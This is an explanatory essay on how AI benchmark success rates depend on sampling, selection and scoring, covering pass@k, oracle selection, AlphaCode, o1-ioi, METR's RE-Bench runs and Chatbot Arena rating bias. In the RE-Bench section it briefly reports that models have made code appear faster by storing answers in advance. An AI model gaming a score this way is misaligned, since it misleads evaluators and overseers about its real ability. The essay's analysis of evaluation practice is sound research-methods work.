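# When selecting among many AI samples describes what a system can do

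## How models are sampled, selected from and scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. When given the same question twice, it usually produces different answers. Developers use this variation by drawing ten, a hundred or even a million answers to a single problem, then selecting one through a set of tests, a vote among the answers, a second model that rates them, or a person. A well-chosen answer can be right far more often than one taken at random, so the same model can have very different success rates depending on how its answers are selected.

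*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. It introduced Codex, OpenAI's model for writing Python, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one answer per problem and 70.2% with 100 answers per problem, where a problem counted as solved if any of the 100 programs worked. Both figures are correct, but the paper's abstract uses the word "solve" for both, so distinguishing them requires a few more terms.

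### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

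Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which a customer-support program must choose its next step in a refund dispute. Looking up the order has a probability of about 64%, escalating the case 20%, asking for clarification 14%, and refusing the request 2%. A "greedy" decoder always takes the most likely option. A sampling decoder draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in roughly one run out of three it starts with something other than the lookup. Everything after that token depends on it, so two runs that differ at the first step may have quite different outcomes.

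A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The softmax divides every score by the temperature before converting it to a probability, so lowering the temperature makes the top-scoring option more likely and raising it makes the probabilities more even. In the refund example, the lookup has a probability of 87% at temperature 0.5 and 45% at temperature 2. The best temperature depends on how many answers are drawn. For a mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best with one answer per problem and 0.8 with a hundred, since a hundred near-copies of the same program leave little to choose from.

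On real servers, outputs often vary even at temperature zero, which should remove the variation because the decoder always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 engineering post from Thinking Machines, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

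The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the result. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. When two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digit can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy decoding gave different outputs on different types and numbers of graphics processors, and that higher numerical precision removed nearly all of the difference. A score from a single run at temperature zero is therefore still one sample from a range of possible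 scores, though the range is usually narrower than at higher temperatures.

From here on, a *sample* means one complete output drawn from a model for a given task, however long. For example, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) counts a model's whole attempt to fix a real bug in a software project as one sample, even though each attempt involves many rounds of opening and editing files.

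### Generator, selector and scorer

A published success rate depends on a generator, a selector and a scorer. The *generator*, which is the model with its decoding settings, produces the samples. The *selector*, or filter, chooses which sample to submit. The *scorer* decides whether that sample counts as correct. If a student writes five drafts of an essay and submits one for marking, the student is the generator and selector, and the examiner is the scorer. If the examiner instead reads all five drafts and records the best mark, nobody acts as selector, and the mark no longer measures how well the student chooses.

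In *best-of-n*, the system draws n samples, a selector ranks them, and the user gets the top one. The ranking may come from a separately trained scoring model or simply from the probabilities that the generator assigned to the text. *Majority voting*, which some papers write as cons@n, takes the most frequent final answer among n samples. It doesn't require judging quality, but the answers must be easy to compare, as numbers are. In *verifier filtering*, a checker accepts, rejects or scores each sample after testing it, for example by running a program on known inputs or passing a formal proof through proof-checking software. A verifier may reject every sample, which leaves the user without an answer, or accept a wrong one, which is called a *false positive*.

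The choice of selector can matter as much as the choice of model. Chen and colleagues also trained an improved version, Codex-S, and measured it on HumanEval in three ways. With one sample per problem, it solved 37.7% of the problems. When they drew 100 samples per problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, roughly the text that the model rated most likely, it solved 44.5%. When they instead kept any sample that passed the problem's unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its output, it solved 77.5%.

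The last of these figures needs care because the same unit tests were used both to choose the sample and to score it. This is *oracle selection*, which means choosing with knowledge that only the scorer has, such as an answer key or hidden tests. The paper acknowledges this, describing "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". It also gives an example where no such oracle exists. A programmer who wants an automatic completion for a half-written line has no tests to run and wants to see one suggestion. The method that scored 44.5% would still work there.

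A test suite that a programmer already has is an ordinary verifier rather than an oracle, because the programmer can run it on every sample whenever the system is used. The same holds for a proof checker once someone has stated the theorem in formal language. Brown and colleagues divide their five benchmarks this way. The programming and formal-proof tasks come with automatic checks. Two sets of mathematical word problems had no such check, so they compared every sample's final answer with the answer key, which they call an oracle verifier. The key can also be wrong, and one mislabelled answer kept their larger Llama model from reaching 100% on grade-school arithmetic problems.

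A *model*, the trained network that turns text into token probabilities, is distinct from the product around it. Hydari and Iqbal place the model inside a larger loop of instructions, memory, tools and safeguards, any of which can change the output without changing the network. Below, the *deployed system* means the model together with the sampling, selection and budget in effect when someone uses it.

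The *sampling budget* is the number of samples drawn per task, together with the money and time they take. It belongs in the description because a cheap model with many attempts can outperform an expensive one with a single attempt. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct five attempts at each of a set of software faults, and at least one attempt succeeded on 29.62% of them, for $10.80 in total. GPT-4o, with one attempt per fault, repaired 24.00% for $39. Both costs are at 2024 prices. Achieving the 29.62% rate in practice requires a way to recognise the successful attempt among the five.

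### Pass@1 and pass@k

*Pass@1* is the chance that a single sample is right. Le, Nguyen and colleagues describe it as what a user would experience from a single query (*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, 2026). *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k samples is right, whether or not anyone could tell which. Brown and colleagues call this quantity *coverage* and pair it with *precision*, which is how often one can pick out the correct samples from the collection.

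Researchers calculate pass@k for each problem in a benchmark and then average the results. This average can't be calculated from the average pass@1 alone, because two models that both score 5% at pass@1 can have different pass@10 scores. A model with a 5% chance of solving every problem has a pass@10 of about 40%, while a model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest has a pass@10 of 5%. Real models fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems on which a single sample from Codex succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With a hundred samples, Codex would almost certainly solve each of the first two at least once, and would have about a 39% chance of solving the third.

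The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples for each problem and see whether any of them is right. Work from 2019 on turning pseudocode into programs did this. The trouble is noise: each problem yields a bare yes or no, and a second run may turn many of the answers around. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of samples, n, count the number c that are right, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

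where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain only wrong samples, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one right sample. The formula thus gives the average result over every group of k that the n samples could form, and it costs no further sampling. For HumanEval they drew 200 samples per problem and reported values of k up to 100.

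It is also *unbiased*, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many repetitions. If the samples are independent and each has probability p of being right, the chance that k samples all fail is (1−p)^k. This holds for every group of k taken from the n samples, so the fraction of groups in which every sample fails also averages out to (1−p)^k. The appendix of the Codex paper reaches the same result algebraically, by summing over the possible values of c.

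Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k as 1 − (1−p̂)^k, where p̂ is the measured pass@1, gives results that are too low on average. The underestimate shrinks as the number of samples, n, grows, but does not quite disappear even when n is more than five times k, so a model could seem better because its developers drew more samples. *PythonSaga* (2024), which introduces another programming benchmark, notes that the developers of the StarCoder model used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models behind a company's interface. The unbiased formula allows such scores to be compared without this distortion, though those based on 20 samples are noisier.

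### Five right answers in a hundred

Take one problem and 100 samples, of which 5 are right. Pass@1 is 5/100, or 5%.

Pass@10 is the probability that a group of ten samples, chosen at random from the hundred, contains at least one of the five right answers. The first right answer falls outside the group with probability 90/100. If it does, the second also falls outside with probability 89/99, and the remaining three follow with probabilities 88/98, 87/97 and 86/96. The product of these five fractions, about 0.584, is the probability that the group misses every right answer. Pass@10 is therefore 1 − 0.584, or about 42%. The shortcut formula gives 40%.

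Drawing ten samples once would have given an estimate of either 0% or 100% for this problem. The estimate from a hundred samples is steadier but still far from exact. If three of the hundred had happened to be correct, it would have been 27%, and if seven had, 53%. This is one reason researchers average over many problems.

Suppose a user asks the question, the system draws ten samples, and the user sees one answer. There is a 42% chance that at least one of the ten is right, but the user's chance of seeing a right answer depends on how the system picks. If it picks at random, the user gets a right answer 5% of the time, the same as with a single sample, and a poor selector could do worse. If it uses the answer key to pick, the user gets a right answer 42% of the time.

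The selector's task is harder than one might assume from the 42%. Among the groups of ten that contain any right answer, about four in five contain exactly one. A majority vote would miss it if any two of the nine wrong answers agreed, while a reliable test would find it every time. With the same model, question and ten samples, the success rate ranges from below 5% to 42% depending on the selection method, which leaves open which rate describes what the system can do.

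## The case for counting selection as part of the system

One answer is that the fair rate is the one a user gets. On this view, when a system draws several samples and a selector picks one to return, the success rate of the picked sample fairly describes what the system can do, provided that the same selector runs with the same information and resources whenever someone uses the system. In the ten-sample example, 42% is then the true rate of a system whose owner can run a reliable test on all ten samples. If telling right samples from wrong ones requires the examiner's answer key, no system that a user could run has that rate.

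Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025), a newsletter article, turns this view into a rule that a company may report results from many parallel samples only if it sells a product that draws them. The article also considers comparing every model at its peak, or publishing the computation used on each question and comparing models that used similar amounts. Companies rarely release the data for either approach, so readers tend to judge models by what users can buy.

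### The argument in four steps

1. A fixed procedure that takes in a task and returns an output is a system, whatever happens inside it.
2. A claim about what a system can do concerns the outputs it hands over, given the information and resources it has in use.
3. A selector that needs nothing beyond that information and those resources is part of the procedure.
4. The success rate of the selected output is therefore the system's own success rate.

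A bare model produces only probabilities, and a decoder has to choose every token before there is any text to score. This makes it hard to reject the opening step by insisting that only the bare model counts. Selection also happens inside what evaluators treat as a single attempt. *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes how METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models carry out tasks on their own, ran DeepSeek-V3 inside a program called Triframe. At each step the model wrote a plan and proposed six commands, three based on the plan and three not. It then rated each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and Triframe executed the one with the highest average. In a run of a hundred steps, the model would write six hundred commands and Triframe would discard five hundred, yet this counts as one run. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why choosing once among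 six finished runs is not.

Some public leaderboards already measure the whole procedure. SWE-bench, which tests AI on bug reports from real software projects, describes its full leaderboard as a comparison of "arbitrary systems", including ones that make several attempts and review them. It has a separate board for comparing language models directly.

The second step matches how people judge each other. Contest programmers receive a few example tests with each problem, and they often run, debug and rewrite a program many times before submitting it. Judges count only the submissions. The same principle also counts against a system that writes a correct program but discards it during selection, because the user gains nothing. *Best-of-N Is an Architecture, Not a Benchmark Trick*, a post on the engineer's blog tianpan.co, makes this point about commercial products, which must choose one attempt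 to show the customer.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) sets a clear precedent for the third step. AlphaCode is DeepMind's system for programming contests, which writes many programs for each problem, filters them and submits a few. Li and colleagues allow any method of filtering that uses only information available to human competitors. The filter can run the example tests printed with the problem, but not the hidden tests that the judges use. This rule is easy to apply in a contest because every competitor gets the same information.

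Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction, in a setting without contest rules, between ranking Codex-S's programs by log-probability and picking them with an oracle. The model computes log-probabilities as it writes, so ranking by them requires no outside knowledge. By the argument above, the 44.5% that Codex-S reached with this ranking is the success rate of a real system that draws a hundred programs and shows the top-ranked one. Ranking gained 6.8 percentage points over a single sample, about a sixth of the oracle's 39.8-point gain.

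The conclusion follows from the steps, but they leave open whether the model or the system around it deserves credit for a success. The argument is weakest at the phrase "in use", which a developer can interpret too broadly.

### Four conditions

A developer could give the selector information that users lack, or spend more on each task than users would. The selector could grade its own choice, or the developer could choose a procedure after seeing which one scored best. Counting selection as part of the system therefore requires a condition to address each of these problems.

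The selector may use only information it will have when someone runs the system. This is Li and colleagues' rule, applied to users instead of competitors. *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference* (2026), which tests ways of adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs, makes the same distinction. It describes choosing the best candidate for each sample after seeing the scores as "oracle behavior, not deployment", and treats it as an upper bound.

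In algorithm selection, a program decides which of several solvers to run on each problem. Researchers in this field have long reported the score of the chooser they built alongside the score of a "virtual best solver", which is what a perfect chooser would achieve. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (2026) calls this pairing the field's standard format and cites AutoFolio, a selector from 2015, as an example.

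The two scores can be far apart. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with eight attempts at each. The models developed their work on visible cases, and the benchmark scored it on hidden ones. On 21 of the tasks, picking the attempt with the best visible score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random attempt. An oracle that picked by the hidden score gained about twice as much, but a user could get only the 6.4 points. A bad selector may gain nothing. In a worked example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gives the same rating to four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The answers it selects have an average quality of about 0.74, the same as random picks.

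The evaluation should not use a larger budget per task than the system will have in use. Li and colleagues partly address this with two limits. They fix the number of samples, k, because AlphaCode's success rate rises with it, and they limit submissions, usually to ten. The submission limit imitates the penalty that contests impose for wrong answers and stops a system from repeatedly trying the hidden tests. Without it, a system could submit all k samples, and the measure would become pass@k, which they call an upper bound.

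Li and colleagues fix k to make evaluations comparable with each other. The further requirement that the budget in the test should match the budget in use is an inference from the second step of the argument, and it is close to Interconnects' rule about products. Resources other than sampling also affect results. In an engineering article about coding agents, Anthropic reports that infrastructure alone produced a gap of six percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between its most and least generously resourced set-ups.

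Something other than the filter should score the selected sample. This too is an inference, made because a filter that also does the scoring will count any wrong sample it picks as a success. Drawing more samples makes the problem worse, because each one is another chance for the filter to accept a wrong answer. In OWE-Bench, the finished work scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. Li and colleagues found that in earlier contest datasets, at least 30% of the programs that passed every test were wrong.

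Even a separate set of tests may miss what users care about. METR (2025) therefore scored agents' work on open-source software with both the original programmers' tests and manual review. It suspected that agents do better on work that a computer can check. If so, automatic scores would overstate how useful agents are on other work.

Developers should fix the selection procedure before they know the results they will report. The nearest precedent is *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference*, which separates its oracle from a single configuration chosen on training data and applied unchanged to new data. The statistical reason for extending this practice to every selector is the same reason scientists object to p-hacking.

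### The comparison with p-hacking

P-hacking is running many statistical analyses and publishing the one that came out significant. A researcher who tests twenty useless drugs at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding that at least one "works". The same formula gives the chance of at least one success in twenty AI samples when each has a 5% chance of being right, which raises the question of whether picking one program out of twenty is also a form of p-hacking.

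Selecting a working program from many AI samples differs from running many trials and reporting only the successes that happened by chance. Those successes would probably disappear if the trials were repeated. A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce such a result, so unreported attempts change what it means. A program that sorts lists correctly will keep doing so however many broken drafts came before it, though those drafts make it more expensive.

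The comparison does hold when someone chooses by the same noisy figure they then publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents a case on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turned the votes into ratings, and it let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the rating of their favourite. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

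To measure the effect of selection alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A company that published only the higher rating would still have gained four places without improving its model. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error of one rating is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

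The versions a company tests usually differ, and picking the best one is sensible engineering because users get a better model. The bias comes from publishing the same rating the company used to choose that version. The company could remove this bias by choosing with one batch of votes and publishing a rating from a fresh batch.

The same problem can arise in the choice of filter. A team might try many filters on a benchmark and publish only the best score. Chen and colleagues tried at least three ways of ranking Codex's programs. Mean log-probability and a "back-translation" score both beat a random pick, while the sum of the log-probabilities could do slightly worse than random, probably because every extra token lowers the sum and so favours short programs. Choosing among three rules on 164 problems is unlikely to inflate the best score much by luck, but choosing among several hundred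 could. The remedy is again to choose the filter on one set of problems and report results on another.

### Proof checkers and code completion

Formal proofs appear to violate the condition on scoring. Suppose a mathematician states a theorem in a formal language, a model writes a thousand attempted proofs, and a proof checker accepts one of them. The checker's acceptance both selects the proof and serves as its only score.

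This is harmless because the condition exists to catch samples that fool the filter. In a formal system, a proof is correct when every step follows the rules, which is what the checker tests. The mathematician has the checker too, so selection uses no information that she lacks. For tasks like this, pass@k equals the success rate that a user gets at the same budget. The condition therefore needs an exception that lets the filter's verdict serve as the score when passing the filter is what the user asked for. The exception covers only the formal statement. If the mathematician mistranslated her theorem, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong statement, and someone has to catch that error separately.

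Unit tests rarely qualify for this exception. HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem, and a program can pass all of them and still fail on another input. The user asked for a function that works, and passing the tests is only evidence that it does.

Code completion raises a different difficulty, because the right figure depends on who is using the tool. For a programmer without tests, the figure for Codex-S is 37.7% if the tool draws one program and 44.5% if it draws a hundred and ranks them. Chen and colleagues point out that some software teams write the tests before the function, and that most require new code to pass tests before they accept it. They defend sampling until a program passes as an approximation to ordinary programming, which involves repeated attempts and bug fixes. For a programmer who has tests, a figure near the oracle's 77.5% becomes relevant, though it measures how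 often the tool finds a program that passes her tests, and such a program may still be wrong.

A system can also write its own tests. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab built a system for SWE-bench that produces ten candidate repairs for each bug, each with a test script. It uses the scripts to vote on the candidates, keeps three, and picks the winner with a further routine. This selector therefore meets the condition on information even when the programmer has no tests. Writing and running the scripts counts towards the budget, and if the scripts lead the system to favour a wrong repair, that counts against it.

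### Best-of-k on RE-Bench

RE-Bench is METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, in which agents try to get the best score within a time limit. When METR tested DeepSeek-V3 on it, each run lasted thirty minutes. METR used the better of two runs as the one-hour result, the best of four as the two-hour result, the best of eight as the four-hour result, and so on.

METR's calculation resembles oracle selection in that the final score decides which run counts, but agents on RE-Bench can usually see their score as they work. Joel Becker of METR (joelbkr) points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that a simple program could therefore launch the short runs one after another and keep the one with the highest score. That program would count as a system under this argument, and it would get the same results as METR's calculation. METR also counts the time of every run against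 the budget, including the runs it discards.

METR left out one task, a small experiment on scaling laws, because it thought taking the best of several runs would unfairly reward luck. Models often did well on that task by picking lucky numbers. If an agent can't tell which of its guesses is the lucky one, choosing that guess requires knowledge that only the scorer has.

The condition on scoring is harder to meet here because the visible score is used to select the run and is also reported as the result. METR has seen models make code appear faster than it is by storing answers in advance, and a rule that keeps the highest score would select such a run. METR therefore reviewed some of the runs by hand and found no cheating by DeepSeek-V3.

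METR applied the same kind of selection to humans as to models. It had 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. It estimated what a person could do in 16 hours by taking the better of two experts' attempts, and in 32 hours by taking the best of four. This may underrate humans, since one expert with 16 hours could build on the work from the first eight.

The results depend heavily on the time allowed. With eight hours per task, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile. With 16 hours, it roughly matched what OpenAI's o1 achieved in one hour. A claim that the two models perform equally well on these tasks would be misleading unless it included those time budgets.

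### A filter that nobody can buy

In May 2025, Anthropic reported two sets of scores for its new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 bug reports. In ordinary use, Opus 4 fixed 72.5% of the bugs and Sonnet 4 fixed 72.7%. With what Anthropic called "high compute", they fixed 79.4% and 80.2%. To get the higher scores, the company sampled several attempts at each fix, discarded those that broke the tests already visible in the project, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Anthropic said this selection used no information from the hidden tests.

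The higher scores meet the condition on information, and the hidden tests provide a score separate from the filter's. But customers could not use the scoring model, so Interconnects calls the presentation "arguably misleading." It acknowledges that users would benefit from a scoring model but could not benefit from a pass@10 figure, and it expected Anthropic to release a product of this kind soon. Anthropic's account of the method also doesn't state the number of attempts, so readers can't work out how much computation the extra seven points took.

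The higher scores reasonably describe what Anthropic's own engineers could do with the filter running, but they are wrong as a description of the product on sale. Step two of the argument concerns the resources a system has in use, and the product had no such filter. If Anthropic shipped the filter and kept the same budget, the scores would be true of the product too.

A safety evaluator has reason to count any filter that someone could plausibly build as part of the system, even if no one sells it, because an attacker with the model could build one. METR, which tested DeepSeek-V3 for dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, notes that this kind of evaluation requires drawing out everything a model can do. A customer choosing between products, however, has reason to ignore such a filter until it is for sale.

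### Which budgets count as available

If a filter that someone could build can count as part of the system, it seems that any number of samples someone could pay for can too. For example, Codex had about a 39% chance of solving the HumanEval problem with a hundred samples, and would have a more than 99% chance with a thousand. Given a test good enough to pick out a correct sample, Codex "can" solve the problem, and the same reasoning applies to any problem on which its chance of success is above zero.

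Without the condition on budget, exhaustive search would count as being able to prove theorems. A simple program could list every possible string of symbols in order of length and run a proof checker on each one. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of every theorem that has one. The program meets the other three conditions: its procedure is fixed in advance, it uses no secret information, and nobody would dispute the checker's verdicts. But it is useless, because finding all but the shortest proofs would take longer than anyone could wait.

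A developer can partly answer this objection by publishing the success rate at several budgets, with the cost of each. The claim "the system can solve this" then becomes "the system solves this 39% of the time for the price of a hundred samples", which a reader can check. Publishing these rates doesn't settle which budget to use for a single figure or a comparison with people.

Becker argues that many benchmarks let AI systems do so little work that their scores understate what the systems can do. One example is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Its creator estimates that each problem would take a person a few hours, which is hundreds of dollars of work, while an AI run costs at most a few dollars. On PaperBench, which tests the ability to reproduce research papers, people with machine-learning PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times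 as long, and their score was the best of three attempts.

Becker offers two definitions of an adequate budget. The system may spend until its performance stops improving or, for readers who care about cost, until it has cost more than a person would for the same task. The first definition sets no limit if performance keeps improving, as it did in Becker's example from RE-Bench, where he and his colleagues expected the curve to flatten with more samples and it never did. The second does set a limit, which rules out the program that lists every string. It also makes practical sense, since an employer who would pay a person $300 for a task could pay an AI system the same. But it works only for tasks that people can do and when someone knows what they charge.

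More labour also helps only if the system can use it. On RE-Bench, an agent can use the visible score to choose which attempts to keep, but many kinds of work have no such score. Becker says it is unclear which tasks benefit from more spending, and suggests that large software projects and experiments with many cheap options are good candidates. A reader commenting on his post predicts that returns from best-of-k will be logarithmic at best, so each doubling of spending would bring at most the same improvement as the last.

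How a system divides its budget also affects its results. Cole and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either one full-length run on an engineering task or two runs of half the length. With two runs, they submitted the one that scored better on the visible cases. Across five tasks, the single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average. Even an oracle that always chose the better short run would have scored 3.4 points below the long run. So for current agents on long tasks, a best-of-k figure can understate what the same hours would achieve in a single run.

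The budget can also reverse a comparison between models. In OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full limit. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit, where one attempt cost about $105. Selecting the best of eight attempts by hidden score raised Fable's average from 54.6% to 68.3%. Eight attempts would cost about $840 per task, excluding hardware. A company might pay this for an aircraft design, but it would still need its own way to identify the best attempt.

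The time limit a system is given can affect its score even when it doesn't use all the time. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft task instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the shorter limit, it often stopped after about an hour. To match the budget a system has in actual use, an evaluator therefore has to match the limit the system is told as well as the resources it spends.

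## AlphaCode and later systems in programming contests

Organisers of programming contests set many of these limits in advance. They decide how much time contestants have, what contestants may see and how many programs they may submit, and they score each submission on hidden tests. Developers who enter an AI system therefore have less room to choose conditions that suit it. Several developers have built systems that write thousands of programs and submit only a few, so contests are a good place to apply the four conditions on information, budget, scoring and choosing the procedure in advance.

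### How AlphaCode gets from a million programs to ten

DeepMind tested AlphaCode on problems from Codeforces, a website that holds weekly contests. Contestants typically have about three hours for five to ten problems. Each problem has a long description and one or two example tests, which show an input and the correct output. The site runs each submission on hidden tests and tells the contestant whether it passed, but not always why it failed.

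For each problem, AlphaCode samples up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. Most of these would otherwise be near-copies, so the system adds random labels to the prompt, such as the topic tag "greedy" or a difficulty rating between 800 and 3,500. The prompt also labels the solution as correct, because Li and colleagues trained the model on human-written programs labelled correct or incorrect.

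The system then runs every program on the example tests and discards the ones that fail, about 99% of the total. For roughly one problem in ten, no program passes. For the others, thousands may remain, many of them the same solution written in different ways.

AlphaCode groups the surviving programs by behaviour to avoid submitting the same mistake ten times. A second model reads the problem and writes new test inputs. The system runs every surviving program on these inputs and puts programs with identical outputs in the same cluster. It has no correct outputs to compare them with, so this step can't show directly which cluster is right. AlphaCode then submits one program per cluster, starting with the largest, up to a total of ten. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

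"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" measures the result with *n@k*, the percentage of problems solved when a system draws k samples per problem and submits at most n of them. A problem counts as solved if any submission passes all the hidden tests. For 10@1M, the system has to choose at most ten programs from a million. If n equals k, it can submit every sample, so k@k is the same as pass@k. The gap between pass@k and 10@k is the share of problems for which the system wrote a correct program but did not submit one.

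AlphaCode's largest model, with clustering, solved 21.0% of the validation problems when it submitted ten programs chosen from a thousand samples per problem. It solved 26.2% with ten thousand samples, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million (10@1M). The first two tenfold increases each added more than five percentage points, and the third added 2.4. When Li and colleagues chose the ten programs at random, without filtering, drawing more samples did not raise the success rate. Even with filtering and clustering, the success rate was well below pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one sample was correct.

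The 34.2% figure is probably a little generous, because Li and colleagues also used the validation problems to make design choices. With a hundred thousand samples, the same system solved 29.6% of the problems in a separate test set, compared with 31.8% in the validation set. They attribute the difference to the mix of problems and to some overfitting. The test-set figure better meets the condition that the procedure be fixed in advance, although it comes from fewer samples than the 34.2% figure.

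### AlphaCode's place among human contestants

Li and colleagues also simulated AlphaCode's entry into ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. They submitted its programs to the site, which judged them on its own hidden tests. With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average, slightly below the median participant. It used an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved.

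In two further runs, Li and colleagues removed the limit of ten submissions. AlphaCode rose to the top 48.8%, using an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem. Codeforces allows this, since it penalises wrong submissions but doesn't limit their number, though Li and colleagues call it "not human-like". A contestant could have earned either placing under the rules. In the unlimited runs, however, selection depended more on the hidden tests, because the system could keep submitting programs until one passed.

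AlphaCode's speed mattered more than the submission limit. Contestants lose points for taking longer, and because these runs were simulated, Li and colleagues had to estimate when each program would have been ready. AlphaCode would have placed in the top 48.4% on average if it had submitted as early as possible, and in the top 77.2% if it had submitted as late as possible. They attribute this range to the number of processors drawing the samples. AlphaCode's estimated rank therefore depends on the amount of hardware as well as the number of programs.

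The contest results meet the condition that the procedure be fixed in advance. Li and colleagues entered a combination of two models because it had done best on the validation problems. The combination did slightly worse than the larger model alone, but they still reported its result.

AlphaCode and human contestants received different information in one small respect. Some problems accept several correct outputs, and a program that prints a different one from the example would fail AlphaCode's filter. For these problems, human contestants saw the original example output, but Li and colleagues changed it to the most standard answer for AlphaCode, which they acknowledge gave their system a slight advantage.

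The model that writes test inputs is a harder case because its training data included hidden tests from past problems. It still meets the condition, since human contestants can study those tests too. Codeforces publishes them after each contest, apart from very long ones. All of AlphaCode's training data was public before the first validation problem appeared, and on a new problem the input-writing model receives only the description. Training it on hidden tests for the problem being solved would break the condition.

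To make their scoring stricter, Li and colleagues created extra tests by altering existing inputs and kept those on which 30 correct human solutions produced the same output. AlphaCode couldn't use this method to select its submissions, because no correct solutions are available during a contest.

### Three scores for o1-ioi

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, and each problem is divided into subtasks with different limits on the input. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on every subtask. A program too slow for the largest inputs can therefore still earn some points.

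In 2024 OpenAI ran its o1-ioi system on the olympiad's problems under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours to solve all six. The underlying model, a version of o1 with extra training on programming, writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the system extended AlphaCode's selection procedure. The system drew 10,000 programs for each subtask, had the model write test inputs, and clustered the programs by their outputs. It ranked the clusters using a trained scoring model and the programs' results on public and model-written tests. When a submission earned full marks on a subtask, the system moved on and used the successful program to rule out candidates for harder versions of the same task.

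The paper gives three scores for o1-ioi:

- 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the system selected
- 156 points on average with 50 submissions picked at random
- 362.14 points with 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360. Only the score of 213 belongs to the system as OpenAI entered it, which placed in the 49th percentile. A weaker system with no useful filter would have scored 156 within the rules, so that score is a baseline for measuring the filter's value. Selection added 57 points, a little over a quarter of the distance from 156 to 362.14.

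The score of 362.14 relied on 10,000 submissions, which the contest rules would not allow. The official judge tests every program and the best result counts, so selection depends entirely on the hidden tests. This is pass@k adapted to a contest with partial marks. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 olympiad allowed one submission per minute. At that rate, 10,000 submissions to a single problem would take almost seven days.

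The 213-point score meets all four conditions. The selector used information that contestants also had, the system drew its samples during the contest, and the organisers' tests determined the score. OpenAI had set the weights in its ranking formula by simulating submissions to earlier olympiads, so it could not have fitted them to the 2024 results.

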